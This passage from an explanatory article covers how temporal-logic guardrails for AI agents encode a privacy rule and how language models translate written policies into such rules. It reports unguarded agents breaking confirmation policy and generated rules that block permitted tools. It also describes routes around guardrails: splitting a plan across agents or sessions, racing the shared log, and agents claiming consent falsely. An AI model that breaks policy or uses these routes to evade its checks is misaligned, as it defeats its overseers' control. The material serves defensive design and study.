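| send a lunch invitation, read Ms Ito's record | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| read Ms Ito's record, send a lunch invitation | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
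| read Ms Ito's record, send its contents | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Translating the word "and" directly into dynamic logic doesn't help. F(r&s) forbids reading (r) and sending (s) in the same step, which is how people understand "don't text and drive", but it forbids nothing for an agent that does one act at a time. F(r∪s) uses choice, the formal counterpart of "or", and forbids each act on its own, because prohibition distributes over choice.

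The same-record reading is closest to what most companies would want, but it is the hardest to enforce. Ordinary LTL has no variables for records, so the company needs either a separate formula for each record or a first-order version of the logic. Kamath and colleagues compare Agent-C's language to such a version. The guardrail also has to detect details from Ms Ito's record in a message, even if the message paraphrases them.

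The office rule also requires consent, and one confirmation could cover either a single act or a whole batch. The choice of reading can greatly change the measured rate of violations. Yu and colleagues tested an agent without a guardrail on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the policy requires the customer's confirmation before changes. Of the agent's calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the policy if each change needed its own confirmation, while 36.8% of the same calls did if one confirmation could cover a batch.

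If each reading is a finite automaton, a program can find a shortest trace that one reading allows and the other prohibits. The company can then ask whoever wrote the sentence whether the agent may take those steps. Most people find this easier to answer than a question about formulas.

### A plan split between agents or sessions

The formulas above describe one trace, but a company may run many agents over many sessions. Suppose one agent reads Ms Ito's record at 10:00 and passes a summary to a second agent, which sends it to a supplier at 10:10. Meanwhile, at 10:07, a third agent sends a lunch invitation. What the guardrail blocks depends on whether the state Exposed belongs to an agent, to the company or to the information:

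| What is "exposed" | Lunch invitation, 10:07 | Summary, 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent that has read a record | allowed | allowed |
| The whole company | blocked | blocked |
| Whatever contains details from the record | allowed | blocked |

Only the third option classifies both messages correctly, and it requires a label that stays attached to the information. A language model can draw on anything in its context, so the cautious policy is to label everything the second agent writes after it receives the summary, including its own lunch invitations, which would then need consent too.

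A plan can also span two sessions. The Agent-C version of the office rule counts the records the agent has read during a task. If the agent reads a record and saves a note in one task, then sends the note in the next, the count for the second task is 0 and the message goes out. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Agentic AI* that agents increasingly keep long-term memories. The label therefore has to last as long as the note, even if the session ends.

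To apply the rule across agents and sessions, a guardrail needs a shared record with at least the following:

- which agent performed each act, and for whom
- which private record the agent read, and which consent covers it
- every transfer of information between agents, and every note that one session leaves for another
- a single order for all these events

According to Lotfi and colleagues, the protocols agents use to delegate tasks to each other don't reliably supply the first item. In Agent2Agent, which they call the dominant standard, an agent can identify only its immediate caller. If that caller was passing on a task, the request doesn't include who started the task or how it reached the agent. Standards for signed chains of delegation exist, but agent protocols make them optional.

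The single order matters when agents act at nearly the same time. If the guardrail approves the second agent's message before the transfer of the summary appears in the record, the message goes out unlabelled. The guardrail can prevent this by treating the transfer as a call that it must log before the second agent receives anything.

The record must also be trustworthy. An agent's statement that "the customer has consented" should not count as consent. The guardrail that Yu and colleagues built accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. In Agent2Agent, by contrast, any authenticated client that obtains a conversation's identifier can read its history and influence later tasks.

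If the second agent belongs to another company, each company may have only part of the record. Kaptein and colleagues argue that detecting a joint breach requires seeing both agents' paths, so if nobody can see both, the company has to stop the plan at the last act it can see. In practice, this means that giving a summary to an outside agent counts as sending it.

### Having a language model write the formula

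Few companies employ people who can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to write it. How well the models do depends heavily on how success is defined.

Getting a formula that a program accepts is now fairly easy. In *ActPlane* (2026), a language-model agent translated 607 policies into rules for a monitor in the operating system. All of them compiled, two only after a second attempt, though a rule that compiles can still forbid the wrong thing. About 28% of the policies depended on an earlier event, so rules about order are common in practice.

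Tests of meaning have given much lower scores, at least for older models. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark for PDDL, a language for planning problems. On it, 96.1% of translations were valid PDDL, but GPT-4o, working without examples, got the meaning right in only 24.8%. For temporal logic, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found that GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula 8.3% of the time, and 14.7% with five examples. Its main error was using names that didn't match the propositions it was given.

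GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones do better on some tasks. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports over 92% correct for each of six models. However, those models were translating video-game testers' goals, which describe a state to reach rather than a course of action to avoid. The software requirements in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) are closer to the office rule. Newcomb and Ochoa had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements five times each, and judged the meaning of all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming viable assistants for work that people still check.

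**PolicyKG.** Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya tested a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 81 pages of a university's policies. In *PolicyKG* (2026), the model first classifies each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or no rule at all, and then writes a logical formula. A fixed program turns the formula into a check on the university's data. The model classified 86.9% of the 443 rules correctly, but it did worse on prohibitions than on obligations:

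| Type of rule | Number | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 290 (94%) |
| Permission | 75 | 49 (65%) |
| Prohibition | 60 | 46 (77%) |

It wrote a well-formed formula for 351 of the rules (79.2%). Most of the failures were long or compound sentences, which are also the most likely to describe a plan. The researchers had test cases for 69 of the finished checks, and those checks scored 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers created the reference answers within the same project.

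The classifier also did badly on a different kind of text. On 200 lease clauses, its average score across rule types fell from 0.810 to 0.370, and its score for permissions was 0.038. Leases use "shall be entitled to" to give a tenant permission, but the classifier treated "shall" as the sign of a duty.

Kaewsawee and colleagues restrict their method to declarative rules and exclude procedures. One of their examples, "Students must register before classes begin", becomes a formula with a single relation named RegisterBefore. The final check only looks for an entry under that name, so some other program has to compare the dates. Translated this way, the office rule would become a ban on an entry called "sentAfterReadingWithoutConsent", and the whole difficulty would be deciding when to create that entry.

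Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the written policy for τ-bench's shop, then ran the ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-8B as the agent. With the generated rules, conformance was 100% and the agent completed 42.11% of tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules differed mainly by adding checks that the rules for other tools already covered.

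Rules with equal scores may not be equivalent, because this comparison left out the hostile tasks and ordinary customers may never reach the cases where two rules give different results. The handwritten rules aren't a perfect standard either, since people wrote the formula that allows a stranger's gift card.

For **NOMOS**, Yu and colleagues, who work for a company, had an open model with 26 billion parameters extract rules from τ²-bench's airline and retail policies. By their own count, 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for retail couldn't work as written. For example, "authenticate the user" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. A larger model made fewer such errors but still produced a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

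A program can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. After repairs, removal of duplicates and a vote among five extractions, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Under the strict reading of confirmation, enforcing the 10 airline rules reduced the share of airline calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%.

One error had no such structural sign. A telecom company's policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending a request while a bill is overdue, the only time one should be sent. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old runs in which the agent had no guardrail. In the successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

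A high blocking rate can also be mistaken for success. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), Mondl, Maisel and Brock translated an 88-rule policy for medical agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. An earlier team had written guardrails by hand for only 23 of the 88. The new rules, when replayed over ordinary tasks, blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. This may be correct, since the policy requires confirmation before changes, but a rule that forbade all changes would have blocked all 259. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules cover, but not how much work an agent can still do under them. They left rules about the order of actions to future work because Cedar keeps no history of what an agent has done.

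### Checking the translation

Lotfi and colleagues object that programs which derive formal rules from written standards can't guarantee completeness, consistency or faithfulness. For the office, completeness would mean that every rule in the handbook has a formula, consistency that the formulas don't conflict, and faithfulness that each formula means the same as its sentence. A program can check consistency without reading the handbook, but it can't check faithfulness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines the goal as having the text and the formal policy agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. It adds that nobody can test this directly, because the text is ambiguous.

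Translating the formula back into words provides a partial check. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a language model given only the formal rule describes it in words, and the system compares that description with the original sentence. This would probably catch the inverted telecom rule. It is weaker against ambiguity, because the model could describe any of the four formulas above as "do not read private records and send messages", which would match the original exactly.

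Concrete traces avoid this problem, because the formula either blocks a trace or allows it. Old logs already contain many traces, but they are mainly useful for finding rules that block too much. To find a ban that is missing or too narrow, someone has to write traces that the guardrail should stop, including ones that no agent has tried yet, and test the formula on them.
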